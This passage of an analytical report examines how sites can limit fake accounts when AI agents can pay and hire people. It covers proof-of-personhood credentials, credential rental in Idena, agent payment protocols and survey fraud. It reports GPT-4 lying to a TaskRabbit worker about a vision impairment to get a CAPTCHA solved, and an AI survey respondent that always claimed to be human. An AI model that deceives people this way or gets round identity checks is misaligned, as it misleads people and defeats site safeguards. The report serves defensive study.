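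A digital identity wallet, an app that stores official credentials, could hold such a proof, but storing credentials in a wallet doesn't make them anonymous. A mobile driving licence, for example, contains the holder's portrait. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) also objects that systems built on official documents don't settle who verifies the verifier.

Acquaintances can vouch that someone is a real person without involving a government or a scanner. In a system called Proof of Humanity, applicants submit a video and a refundable deposit, and at least one existing member has to vouch for them. Members then have several days to challenge the application (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024, *Compressed to 0*). Vouching is better at showing that a person exists than that they don't already have a credential, because someone with two separate social circles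 may get one from each.

Another approach uses the fact that nobody can be in two places at once. At a "pseudonym party", people gather at many venues, all the doors close at the same moment, and each person leaves with one token. No one has to show a document or have their eyes scanned. Idena, a blockchain network, does this online by requiring all its members to take a test at the same time. Both meet Douceur's condition that all identities be tested at once.

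| System | What the person has to do | Members |
|---|---|---|
| World ID | Visit an Orb once | Over 18 million (2026) |
| Passport-based credentials | Scan a passport chip | Open to holders of a suitable passport |
| Proof of Humanity | Submit a video and deposit, and find a voucher | About 17,000 (2022) |
| Idena | Take a two-minute test every one to three weeks | 15,778 at its peak (April 2022) |

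World's figure is the company's own, reported in UC Today's *What If You Weren’t Actually There?* It is three times the 6 million World announced in July 2024, but still amounts to about one person in 450 worldwide.

Platforms have started to accept World ID anyway. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported new or expanded integrations with Zoom, DocuSign, Tinder, Okta and Shopify in April, but said that World had struggled to win over everyday internet users. World said on Business Wire that people had used its ID more than 450 million times. The foundation behind it raised $52.5 million in July, according to PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026).

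In October, World released its ID app in more than 150 countries. Its full "Proof of Human" still requires an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*. World also offers a Selfie Check for less sensitive uses. A site should not treat the Selfie Check as equal to Proof of Human, since Adler and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI could fake selfies.

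### The trade in enrolled identities

Ana's proof shows the forum that somebody enrolled and that whoever is signing up has that person's key. It doesn't show that the enrolled person is the one signing up, because the proof would be just as valid if Ana gave her key to someone else or to an AI agent.

World recognised this problem. According to WorldDAO, its white paper says that a proof of personhood should be "personbound", meaning hard to sell, steal or lose. But in May 2023 people in China, where the project did not operate, were reportedly buying iris scans from residents of Cambodia, Kenya and other countries. CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin faces privacy concerns as iris scan black market emerges* gives prices as low as $30, citing the Chinese outlet BlockBeats.

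World replied that people were trading verified IDs, not iris scans, and that it had detected several hundred cases of fraud. Biometric Update noted that BlockBeats had not established whether the scans were genuine or had worked. The trade showed that people would enrol and sell the result for a modest sum. It does not show that anyone needed World IDs to run bots, because the buyers wanted World's sign-up bonuses, according to ForkLog's *Worldcoin to bolster security to tackle the biometric black market* (2023).

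The price may have fallen sharply since then. Traders Union's *ZachXBT compares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics* reports that in 2026 ZachXBT, who investigates cryptocurrency fraud, shared a screenshot of verified accounts on sale for as little as 50 cents. That is about the typical price of a phone code in the Cambridge index's methodology. But a screenshot shows only the asking price. To find the real price, researchers would have to buy a sample and count the accounts that worked, as Thomas and colleagues did with Twitter accounts.

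World's payments to new members help create this market. People who scan their irises receive a cryptocurrency called WLD, according to Fortune reporter Weiss (2025). These rewards also attract other kinds of fraud. A group in Berlin reportedly took almost $700,000 worth of tokens (Morse, *Grifters reportedly scammed Worldcoin out of almost $700,000 in crypto*).

Unlinkability protects people who buy credentials as well as honest holders. One credential can open an account at every site that accepts it, and no site can tell that others have had trouble with its holder. If an operator pays $30 for a credential and uses it on 500 sites, each account costs 6 cents. SIM farms spread the cost of a card in much the same way by reusing it.

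### What happened in Idena

Idena stopped people from selling their identities, but not from renting them out. It launched in August 2019, aiming to give each member one vote and an equal share of rewards. Every one to three weeks, all members had two minutes to complete a test of six puzzles. Each puzzle showed pictures that told a story in one order and made no sense in another. A few people could finish two tests in that time, or very rarely three. According to Ohlhaver and colleagues, bots had not managed to create fake accounts by the end of the study period in May 2022.

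Idena discouraged sales by locking 20% of each account's earnings as a stake, which the holder could withdraw only by closing the account. Someone who sold their private key still knew it, so they could close the account right after the sale and take the stake. The buyer would also have needed someone to pass the next test.

Operators got around this by paying people to keep taking the test while the operators held the keys. Ohlhaver and colleagues call this puppeteering. In December 2020, a Russian operator told Idena's team that they had found more than 500 people willing to take part for pay in local currency. An Indonesian operator later had more than 1,400 paid accounts. Some participants never saw their keys, and an operator in Egypt used children.

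The work took no more than half an hour and typically earned an account $2 to $14 per test period. Ohlhaver and colleagues put median hourly income at $2.18 in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia, so an operator could pay people the local rate and still make a profit. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of accounts (about 6,000) and 48% of the network's rewards. Three of them held 19% of accounts.

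The researchers identified these operators from public transactions. In all 31 groups with more than 100 accounts, accounts acted at the same moment or in sequence, and funds went to the operator. Willing customers of an account management service could leave the same patterns, but the researchers found no advertising for such a service and no complaints from its supposed customers, and two of the largest operators admitted paying people. Paid lending is therefore the most likely explanation for most of the accounts, though this evidence can't show what each participant understood.

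Nikulin founded Idena and, like Berman, holds its tokens. That could give them a reason to play down the problem or justify the redesign that followed. Idena also paid members for proving they were people, so it created much of the demand. Still, a person appeared every few weeks and software could run the account in between, which operators of a human-only channel would want to prevent.

### Face checks, expiry and penalties

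A site can make credentials harder to lend by checking the holder's face at each use. World's white paper proposes that the holder's phone do this check. In Zoom calls, World's system compares the Orb record with a live selfie and the current video frame, according to ForkLog. This suits a meeting, where the aim is to verify who is on screen, but a survey respondent can pass the check and then let an agent answer.

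Face checks defeat a buyer who has only the key. An operator with 1,000 borrowed credentials would need to reach each credential's owner whenever that owner's account faced a check. But at 72 cents an hour, a one-minute check costs only 1.2 cents in labour, not counting the cost of organising the owners.

An operator who can fool the phone may not need a credential lender. Ohlhaver and colleagues quote the white paper's admission that neither the software on a user's device nor its camera input is fully trustworthy. A site could compare faces on its own server instead, but then it would know what the holder looks like. The same problem arises with the portrait in a mobile driving licence, which OpenID Foundation (2025) gives as an example of biometrically tying a credential to its holder.

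Expiry limits how long a sold or stolen credential works. In Idena, members had to keep renewing their status, so buyers had to rent credentials instead. If a lender charges $2 every two weeks, or about 14 cents a day, the forum spammer, who earns 5 cents a day from each account, would need accounts on at least three forums to make a profit. A shorter expiry period raises the rent but also makes honest people renew more often.

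Letting holders cancel and replace a credential may deter buyers more cheaply. A buyer can't rely on a credential if the seller can return to the issuer the next day, cancel it and get a new one. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, discusses this defence in *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (2023), and Ohlhaver and colleagues cite his essay on the defence's value against coercion. World ID now supports recovery.

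If a replacement credential produces new pseudonyms, a banned user can return by asking for one, so Adler and colleagues warn against making replacement too easy. An issuer that keeps no link between people and keys also can't tell which key to cancel when it replaces a credential. Keeping the link makes replacement safer but gives the issuer more information about its members.

Penalties for lending a credential deter only people who have something to lose. Someone who will never use an American forum doesn't mind if their credential is banned there. Cancelling it everywhere would hurt more, but the forum has only a pseudonym, and unlinkability prevents the issuer from finding out whose it is. A stake can be taken without linking the pseudonym to a person, but it deters lending only if the lender owns the money, and in Idena the operators often controlled it.

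Designers of electronic voting systems have tried giving voters dummy credentials that appear to work but cast no vote. A buyer who can't tell a dummy from a real credential has little reason to pay. Dummy credentials are harder to use on a forum, where the buyer can check whether a post appears.

Idena also tried to limit what the operators could do with their accounts. From March 2021, it let them openly register accounts as a pool, which was cheaper to run but had only one vote. By May 2022, pools of more than 15 accounts made up 61% of the network but had 2.4% of the votes. Members outside any pool had 27% of the accounts and 89% of the votes. The limit worked because the operators wanted rewards more than votes, whereas someone trying to win a vote would have kept the accounts separate.

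### What the limit is still worth

Even if people lend their credentials, one operator can't open more accounts on a site than there are people willing to lend. *The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* proposes judging a scheme by what an attacker pays for each approved key after the first. Ideally, the first key would be free and a second impossible to get. In practice, the price of each further key depends on what the next lender charges, and it should rise once the most willing people have lent theirs.

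If 1% of World's 18 million members lent their IDs, an operator could open up to 180,000 accounts on one site, more than enough to overrun a forum. But each ban uses up a lender. A spammer who runs 5,000 accounts at a time, each lasting ten days, would lose 500 a day and run out of lenders in about a year. If the site checked phone numbers instead, the spammer could keep buying SIM cards.

Credentials protect a vote well if they are expensive. In the earlier example, an attacker needed 2,000 false ballots to win something worth $1,000. At $30 a credential, the ballots would cost $60,000. At 50 cents each, the price in ZachXBT's screenshot, they would cost $1,000, and the attacker would break even. The protection therefore depends far more on the actual price of a working credential than on the number of people enrolled.

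The limit does not stop a survey respondent from letting a single agent write the answers. Adler and colleagues accept that a site wanting to prevent this must rely on detection instead, such as looking for accounts that are active at all hours.

Companies increasingly use credentials to let agents in. UC Today reports that Okta, which sells login systems, is building a product that would let a service limit how much one person's agents can do in total. Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World's tools for banks also include a way to verify agents. Letting agents in this way would suit ticket sales but not surveys.

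### Privacy and the power of the issuer

Privacy advocates object most strongly to World's collection of biometric data. Someone whose iris data is stolen cannot change their irises as they would a password. Privacy Guides' *Sam Altman Wants Your Eyeball* (2025) criticises a venture-funded, profit-making company for building a system that it could impose on everyone. The Conversation points out that users have to trust the company to delete or protect their data, and that technology firms have often broken promises to do so.

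Adler and colleagues reply that a personhood credential need not involve biometrics. They recommend that issuers store as little data as possible, publish parts of their software and submit to audits. Several of them worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive co-founded World, but they say they endorse no particular system. Their reply is a good defence of passport-based credentials, but it is less help to people who want to use a site that accepts only World ID.

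Paying people to enrol raises a further objection, since those who need the money may not feel free to refuse. In January 2025 Brazil's data protection authority barred World from paying for iris scans for this reason. In 2024 Spain's and Hong Kong's authorities had ordered it to stop collecting scans. In October 2025 the Philippine privacy commission told Tools for Humanity, the company that develops World, to halt all data processing, and World said it would appeal, according to Biometric Update. Adler and colleagues note that some governments have lifted earlier restrictions.

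Even a system that keeps its privacy promises could discourage free speech. People may stay silent if they fear that someone can trace their credential, even if no one can. Readers may also dismiss anyone without a credential, and a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. Adler and colleagues raise all these risks themselves. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, adds that whoever controls the Orbs could track people across borders. Unlinkable pseudonyms would not prevent this, because the tracking would work by recognising people's eyes.

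A dishonest issuer could also invent people. If it added 2,000 keys of its own to the list, it could cast 2,000 votes with valid zero-knowledge proofs. An auditor could compare the number of keys with the number of passports used, but would then have to check that the passports were real. That check becomes harder the less an issuer stores about its members.

Adler and colleagues' main proposal for limiting the power of issuers is to have several, so that people can choose one they trust and a site doesn't depend on any single one. But this loosens the limit on accounts per person. If a site accepts three issuers that don't share records, one person can open three accounts. That is a minor problem for a social network, but in an election it could let some people vote three times, so the organisers would have to choose a single issuer or get the issuers to check for duplicates together.

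## What changes when agents can spend money of their own?

An AI agent with money can pay a joining fee, put up a deposit or hire a person, perhaps without asking its operator first. The effect on a site depends on whose money the agent is spending and who has to approve the payment.

### Whose money it is

An operator can let an agent use the operator's card, up to a limit. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes a single-use card that the payments company can restrict to a set amount and merchant. The agent requests the card, and the operator approves each request. A bank knows who the operator is, and the operator gets the bill.

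An operator can also put cryptocurrency in a wallet that the agent controls. Anyone with the wallet's secret key can spend from it, so the agent needs neither a bank account nor approval. According to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), no legal system recognises an AI agent as a person, so the money presumably still belongs legally to the operator.

An agent may earn money and spend it on its own running costs with little supervision. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call an agent economically self-sustained once its expected revenue covers the cost of model calls, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Such an agent would keep running if its operator stopped paying, although its hosting company could still shut it down.

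An agent can get past a fee without earning its own money. If its operator gives it $20, it can pay a $1 fee at each of 20 sites.

### How agents pay, and how much

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched a payment protocol called x402 in May 2025, according to the blockchain network Stellar. When an agent requests a paid service, the server replies with a price and 402, the long-unused web code for "Payment Required". The agent signs a payment authorisation and repeats the request. A company acting as a facilitator checks the signature, records the transfer on a blockchain and pays the network's fee. The agent doesn't have to open an account or fill in a checkout form.

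Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses the different problem of proving that a person authorised a purchase. Google announced it in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, according to Splunk's *The Agent Economy*. AP2 can use x402 for the payment itself.

Card companies have their own schemes. Mastercard's Agent Pay uses payment tokens tied to a verified agent identity, with limits set by the account holder, according to PYMNTS's *Bots Run the Internet. Now Someone Has to Run Them* (2026). In June 2026 Visa and OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to pay through Visa's network. Global News reports that the agent can use a customer's card only at merchants OpenAI has approved, and that people will oversee purchases during the trial. OpenAI's coding agents could later buy computing and other services on their own within a user's limits, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI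 into payments infrastructure* (2026). People can also give an agent access to Link, Stripe's digital wallet, so that it can request Stripe's single-use cards.

x402 is the payment system outsiders can measure best, because its payments are public. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136.7 million payments over 280 days on Base, the blockchain that carries much of x402's traffic. The payments totaled $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each. In 21% of payments, the money provably stayed with the payer or moved in a closed loop. Another 64% passed between wallets the researchers had linked, usually because the same source had funded them. Only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service the researchers could name, and at most $20.3 million could have been genuine trade.

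Even genuine trade need not involve agents, since any script can make an x402 payment. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, began with $52.7 million of payments on three blockchains and removed self-payments, bulk transfers and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. Of the remaining $25.6 million, between 0.6% and 7.5% looked like spending by agents, or about $154,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025. He looked for payers whose payments varied in size, so his test would miss an agent that keeps buying the same thing at the same price.

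This is very little for a supposed new economy, but fake accounts are cheap. Even $154,000 would pay X's $1 fee 154,000 times.

### What agents have earned

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six agents $600 each and let them run until the money was gone. None earned enough to continue, so from 9 May the researchers paid them a basic income of $15 a day. The first money an agent earned outside an assigned task was $5, equal to eight hours of the basic income, from a stranger who bought a collection of its essays about 12 weeks into the project.

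The agent's own blog gives different figures. *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, a post by samiopenlife, describes a budget of $30 a day and a single $50 job building a bot for a client. The researchers' account is probably more reliable than a post written by a language model, but in both the agent earned only a tiny part of what it cost.

A developer in Poland ran a similar test and described it in a funding proposal on Manifund, a site where projects seek donations. He gave an agent 21.5 USDC, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, and told it to pay for itself. After a month it had earned 1.11 USDC, while its server had cost roughly $300.

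Masumori and colleagues blame both the agents' limited abilities and the lack of ways for them to earn. Newer models have since overtaken the ones they used, so a repeat might go better. But a better model would not solve the lack of customers. The Polish developer's agent made 50 submissions to paid contests and similar tasks without a rejection and won first place twice, yet it had almost no customers of its own. When the developer checked the x402 directory in August, he found 15,155 listings with combined sales of about $32,000 in 30 days. One gift-card service made 68% of those sales, and the median listing made two cents a month.

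A few agents have done better. Qu and colleagues cite one that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, according to its builder. They also cite Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social-media account and a wallet, which the BBC called a crypto millionaire in a headline. Most such projects depend on issuing meme coins, cryptocurrencies whose value comes mainly from attention, so their income could disappear quickly.

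Qu and colleagues warn that an agent set to maximise revenue may find that spam or fraud pays better than honest work, but they don't cite an agent that supports itself this way. For now, what agents can spend depends far more on how much their operators will pay than on what the agents earn.

### What the money buys at a sign-up page

In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (September 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier published two emails whose senders said they were AI agents. The first sender reported having a server, $4.75 in a wallet and 24 hours to turn it into $10. Its rules barred it from defeating identity checks or claiming to be human if someone sincerely asked. CAPTCHAs, blocked network addresses, minimum account ages and slow payouts stopped it, and it never got far enough to meet an identity check. A reader suggested a person might be posing as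 an agent, and Schneier replied "Possibly". Still, the obstacles resemble those in OpenLife, where sign-up barriers, phone checks and CAPTCHAs held the agents back and people created accounts for them.

An agent's operator pays the same joining fee as anyone else, but payment no longer suggests that a person is signing up. A card payment still shows that a bank has checked somebody, though single-use cards defeat any limit of one account per card. Stripe's approval step restores a little human work, but at five seconds per approval, an operator could approve 1,000 sign-ups in under an hour and a half. Stripe also plans to let people set spending limits.

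A payment from a cryptocurrency wallet shows even less. Hodge notes that registering ownership of an agent is voluntary and that most owners don't do it. Shared funding, which airdrop projects use as one clue to Sybil attacks, is also becoming less informative. Ling and colleagues point out that legitimate companies routinely fund many customers' agents from one treasury. A detector that treats a common source of funds as proof of a Sybil attack would flag all those customers.

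Agents with their own money can also afford deposits. The $600 that each OpenLife agent started with would cover 60 deposits of $10, and the operator would get them all back if no site found fault with the accounts. But having money doesn't make an agent less likely to forfeit a deposit.

The first email to Schneier describes a task market for agents that asked for no identification. However, one job required a stake of $13.27 to compete for $10.50, and the agent's wallet held only $4.75. The email calls the market "open at the identity layer, closed at the capital layer". A stake like this stops the agent only until its operator adds money.

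Phone codes and CAPTCHA solutions cost very little compared with running an agent. At 10 cents for a code and half a cent for a solution, OpenLife's $15 a day would cover about 140 sign-ups. An agent with its own money pays the same prices, but it could buy help when it meets an obstacle, so its operator need not arrange the purchases in advance.

### Agents that hire people

The best-known example of an AI model getting a person's help dates from 2023, when the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested whether GPT-4 could gain resources and avoid shutdown. ARC's published log shows how much the researchers contributed. They gave the model login details for TaskRabbit, a site where people hire workers for odd jobs. In the prompt, they told it that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs and that opening an account with a solver service required solving one. They then told it to hire a worker.

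The worker asked the model whether it was a robot. According to *The Start Button Problem* (2025), the researchers prompted the model to reason, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the CAPTCHA.

In *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, thinkingaides fairly objects that most people know only sensational versions of this story. The test showed that the model could deceive a worker, but not that it would have found the site, opened an account or obtained money without help.

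In February 2026 a marketplace called RentAHuman opened, where agents can post tasks and pay people through a software interface. By December it advertised more than 787,000 profiles of people for hire. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 tasks collected from the site on 20 February and found that 99 (32.7%) had come through the software interface. People may have posted some of those 99, and the count would miss any tasks that agents posted through the website. The site's labels could not resolve this, because they described the posters of 300 tasks, including all 99, as human.

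*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined the market again on 31 May. Of 779 listings requesting a task, 72 were labelled as coming from an agent or bot, and those came from only 20 displayed names. More than half of the 779 had already been cancelled. One rival market had a single listing and another had none. Agents can advertise for human help, but they don't yet seem to hire many people. Mehta and Deshkumar also found that 35 of the 37 tasks marked as completed showed no worker.

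Eight of their 303 tasks were for help with fraudulent accounts or credentials, and these paid a median of $13 per worker. That is 26 times the highest price Thomas and colleagues found for a phone-verified Google account, so someone who wants accounts in bulk can buy them for much less elsewhere.

Hired people could be more useful to an operator who needs a few very convincing accounts. In YeckehZaare's sample, 190 tasks (24%) involved signing in to, verifying or posting from an account on another service. Many of these may be harmless, such as requests to write about a product. But a worwho posts an agent's text from an old personal account gives the agent the use of a real browser, a real history and perhaps a personhood credential. Renting out credentials, as people did in Idena, would have the same effect.

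### A fee that sorts the wrong way

A flat fee can keep attackers out without also driving out honest people only if those people value an account more than attackers do. Suppose a forum account is worth 50 cents a month to a person and $2 a month to an agent's operator, after subtracting the cost of running the agent. A monthly fee below 50 cents keeps nobody out, a fee between 50 cents and $2 drives out the people but not the agents, and a fee above $2 drives out both.

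People don't all value an account equally. Suppose 900 people and 100 agents want to join, and the amounts an account is worth to the people are spread evenly from nothing to $1, so the average is still 50 cents. Each agent's account is worth $2 to its operator.

| Monthly fee | People who join | Agents that join | Agents' share of members |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| 25¢ | 675 | 100 | 13% |
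| 50¢ | 450 | 100 | 18% |
| 90¢ | 90 | 100 | 53% |
| $1.50 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| $2.50 | 0 | 0 | – |

The forum gets worse well before the fee reaches the average person's limit. Its owner might also think the members who leave after each fee increase are bots.

An agent's account can be worth more than a person's because the agent can use it all day and reply in every thread, while most people visit only occasionally. Agents also make it worthwhile to do things that people wouldn't bother with. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, give the example of job applications, which have become so easy to send that many firms report receiving several times as many as before. A fee would reduce the number of applications, but it might deter a hesitant human applicant before it deters a program that applies everywhere.

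Nobody has measured these values for a real forum, and the $2 is too high for many agents today, since most sellers in the x402 directory earn less than that in a month. But the forum spammer described earlier earns 5 cents a day from each account, or $1.50 a month, which is enough to outbid everyone in the example.

A deposit can cost an agent's operator more than it costs a person if the forum is good at catching abuse. With a $10 deposit and 5% annual interest, a person with a one-in-1,000 chance each month of losing the deposit by mistake pays about 5 cents a month on average. An agent with a 20% monthly chance of losing it costs its operator about $2.04 a month on average, so the operator would lose money. If the agent never breaks a rule the forum can enforce, its operator pays only about 4 cents a month in lost interest.

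### Can a site govern agents through their money?

Money also gives an agent's operator something to lose, so agents with wallets could be easier to govern than anonymous bots. Qu and colleagues discuss giving self-supporting agents a limited legal status, somewhat like a company's, so that courts could fine them and require them to carry insurance or post a bond. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to lower the cost of enforcing contracts and verifying identity.

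According to the first email to Schneier, sites also reward hiding, because an agent gets no better treatment if it declares itself. One of Schneier's readers proposed charging agents for the bandwidth and content they use instead of trying to keep them out. This makes good sense for a news archive or a data service, but it wouldn't help a survey firm, because paying agents would still spoil its results.

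Even where agents are welcome, their money may not cover the harm they do. If an agent has $10 in its wallet and causes $500 of damage, seizing the whole balance leaves the victim with $490 in losses, unless the law allows recovery from the operator. Operators also have a reason to keep balances low. Qu and colleagues describe an arrangement in which each agent keeps enough to run on and sends part of the surplus to its developer. They recognise that full legal personality could turn the agent into a shield for that developer, and they would also hold liable the people who deploy or profit from the agent. That is the right remedy, but it requires finding those people, which is much easier with a card than with a wallet.

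It is also unclear how well fines would deter an agent, because the threat of running out of money can't prevent a mistake the agent doesn't recognise. In OpenLife, an agent that ran out of money would stop, and the agents did change their strategies as their budgets fell. But one of them accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent it.

An operator who breaks the rules on purpose may treat fines as a business expense. If each fake review earns $1 and the site catches one in ten, the fine has to exceed $10 to make the reviews unprofitable. But if the agent's wallet never holds more than $5, the average penalty is 50 cents per review and the operator keeps the other 50. Qu and colleagues add that legal penalties may not deter people who release agents out of ideology or malice, or as an experiment.

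An agent can also move its money before anyone collects a fine. The sender of the first email reported joining the task market with a wallet key made thirty seconds earlier. Ling and colleagues put the network fees for all 136.7 million payments at about $355,583, or a quarter of a cent each, so emptying one wallet into another costs almost nothing. Nearly all x402 money is in USDC, whose issuer, Circle, can freeze coins at a particular address. Freezing coins could help after a large theft, but hardly anyone would go through that process to collect a $10 fine for a forum.

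With a deposit, the site already has the money when the agent breaks a rule. The operator can open a new account from a new wallet, but has to put up another deposit.

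## Which mix of defences suits which channel, and what does it cost honest people?

Some honest newcomers may be unable to afford a deposit that an agent's operator can easily pay. Other defences take up people's time, reduce their privacy or turn them away by mistake. A site therefore has to weigh how much each defence hinders attackers against how much it burdens everyone else.

### The time people spend on CAPTCHAs

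Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues had 1,400 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that paid people for small online tasks, solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the types they had found on popular websites (*An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, USENIX Security 2023). Average solving times ranged from 3.6 to 42.7 seconds, depending on the type. People took about 27% longer when the CAPTCHA interrupted the creation of an account than when solving CAPTCHAs was the whole task. Times also rose by 0.09 seconds per year of age, so a 70-year-old needed about 4.5 seconds more than a 20-year-old.

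People got 50–85% of the puzzles right, while programs described in earlier research got 85–100%. The 50% figure is misleading because it only measures how often people agreed with each other on the hardest distorted text, and agreement rose to 73% once the researchers ignored capitalisation. The image puzzles give a better comparison. People got 81% of reCAPTCHA's and 71% of hCaptcha's harder ones right, while programs that attacked those products got 85% and 98%.

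Of 574 people who started a follow-up study, 174 (30%) quit, and those creating accounts were more than twice as likely to quit as those who had simply agreed to solve CAPTCHAs. Each participant faced ten CAPTCHAs, and no group filled in the forms without them, so a single CAPTCHA on a real sign-up page probably drives away far fewer than 30% of visitors. But the participants were being paid, which gave them a reason to stay that forum visitors don't have.

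Losing even a few honest people to a CAPTCHA can outweigh its benefit to a forum. If 5% of would-be members leave at the CAPTCHA and the forum values each new member at $5, the CAPTCHA costs the forum 25 cents for every person who tries to join, but adds about one cent to what the forum spammer pays for an account. The CAPTCHA is worth using only if it also stops many cruder bots whose owners don't buy solutions.

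In *Dazed & Confused*, Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2023) followed more than 3,600 users of a university's real account-creation and password-recovery pages for 13 months and concluded that sites should stop using reCAPTCHA v2. That is good advice where attackers buy CAPTCHA solutions, since all seven solving services that Ousat and colleagues tested passed the checkbox version of reCAPTCHA v2 every time.

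CAPTCHAs are much harder for blind people. Searles and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Bigham and Cavender in which blind participants took 50.9 seconds on average, compared with 9.9 seconds for people reading distorted text. Audio CAPTCHAs, the usual alternative, had success rates of only 39–43%. A site that treats a failed CAPTCHA as a sign of automation will therefore flag many blind visitors.

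### People without a phone, papers or spare money

A person with no phone can't pass SMS verification. If a site accepts each number only once, a family that shares a phone gets only one account. A passport-based credential excludes people without passports. Others could pass an identity check but have reason to refuse it. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, name undocumented workers and political minorities among the people most likely to refuse biometric checks.

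A flat fee takes poorer people longer to earn. Idena's paid participants in Indonesia typically earned 72 cents an hour, so X's $1 fee would take them 83 minutes to earn. Someone earning $20 an hour would need three minutes. A $10 deposit would tie up almost 14 hours' pay for the Indonesian participants and half an hour's for the higher earner. Charging less in poorer countries would help honest people there, but attackers would then sign up as residents of the country with the lowest fee, just as they buy the cheapest phone numbers.

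A site can offer several ways in, such as a fee, a phone code or a credential, so that fewer people are shut out. But attackers can then choose the cheapest. If the fee is $1 and a phone code costs 10 cents, the fee won't deter anyone buying accounts in bulk, because they can use phone codes instead. An extra route is safest when it is easy for one person to use once but hard to repeat a thousand times. For example, a newcomer without a phone could ask an existing member to vouch for them, and the site could limit how many people each member may bring in.

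### How defences strengthen each other

Suppose the forum spammer wants to keep 1,000 accounts running for a year. At 5 cents a day each, they bring in $18,250. Whenever moderators remove an account, the spammer has to replace it, so the yearly cost of accounts is

**1,000 × (365 / L) × k**

where L is the account lifetime in days and k is the cost of a working account.

| Cost of a working account | Account lifetime | Yearly cost | Yearly profit |
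|---|---|---|---|
| 20¢ | 10 days | $7,300 | $10,950 |
| 20¢ | 5 days | $14,600 | $3,650 |
| 40¢ | 10 days | $14,600 | $3,650 |
| 40¢ | 5 days | $29,200 | –$10,950 |

The spammer still makes money if the forum doubles the entry cost or removes accounts twice as fast, but loses money if it does both. Each time the forum detects and removes an account, the spammer has to pay the entry cost again. If accounts were free, the spammer could replace them daily and lose only a little time. Without removals, a 40-cent entry cost spread over a year would come to about a tenth of a cent a day. An honest member who stays for the year pays the 40 cents once.

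A limit of one identity per person adds to this, because a banned user can't return just by paying again. If each account lasts five days, the spammer needs 73,000 accounts a year. If every ban is also permanent, the spammer must find 73,000 people willing to lend their credentials.

The same combination makes mistakes more serious. Someone wrongly banned from a forum with free accounts can open another account, but under a strict limit their only way back is an appeal. At the earlier estimate of $3.33 per review, a forum that wrongly banned 0.1% of its million members would spend $3,330 reviewing all their appeals. That seems a reasonable price for being able to ban people permanently.

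Combining defences helps less when an attacker can beat several of them with one purchase. A bought account that is old and has a genuine history may satisfy both reCAPTCHA v3 and a minimum account age, so a site gains little by adding the second.

### Signing up to a social network

A fake account on a large network must be worth at least what buyers pay for it. In 2012–13, they paid up to $1.50 for a phone-verified Facebook account. Some buyers, such as scammers, may earn far more than that from one account, so no charge that ordinary users would accept can keep all of them out.

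A social network can tolerate some fake accounts. One more spammer does limited harm, and the network can watch the account for months before acting. It is much less able to tolerate false accusations, because wrongly banning one user in 1,000 on a network of 100 million would shut out 100,000 people.

These conditions favour making it easy to join and watching accounts closely afterwards. The network can admit most newcomers without a visible test and ask for a phone number only when a sign-up looks suspicious, as Google did. Suppose 5% of people have no number the network will accept. Asking everyone for a number would shut out one person in 20, while asking only the 1% of people whom its detector wrongly flags would shut out about one in 2,000, provided that people without an acceptable number are no more likely to be flagged than others.

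The network can also accept each phone number only once, send a second code some days later to catch rented numbers, and remove all accounts that share an operator at the same time. An optional credential would let people without a phone join, but requiring it would heavily burden everyone to solve a problem the network can mostly handle later.

### Paid online surveys

If an agent completes ten surveys a day at $1 each, its account earns $10 a day before running costs, 200 times as much as the spammer's. At that rate, a borrowed credential that costs $30 would pay for itself in three days.

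Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent from OpenAI's o4-mini model. He gave it a new age, income, education and party for each survey. It remembered its earlier answers, so it could stay consistent, for example by reporting three grown-up children and later no time spent at children's sports. He tested it 300 times on each of 20 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who aren't reading. It made ten mistakes in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. When told to type one number if human and another if an AI model, it always gave the human answer.

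Westwood put the cost of having an AI agent complete a survey at about 5 cents, compared with typical pay of $1.50. He also calculated that 10 to 52 false responses could have changed the leader in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election. The polls averaged about 1,600 respondents.

The study shows that a sensible answer is no longer evidence of a human respondent. It provides less evidence on whether an agent could earn a regular income by answering surveys. To save time, Westwood generated the answers without the part of his system that operates the survey page, so the 99.8% result doesn't show whether its typing would look human. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) add in *Reply to Westwood* that passing one survey is much easier than keeping an account on a panel that tracks its members over time. One of them works for the survey platform Prolific and another used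 to advise it, but the objection is fair. Westwood himself writes that an attacker would need to get accounts and be chosen for the sample.

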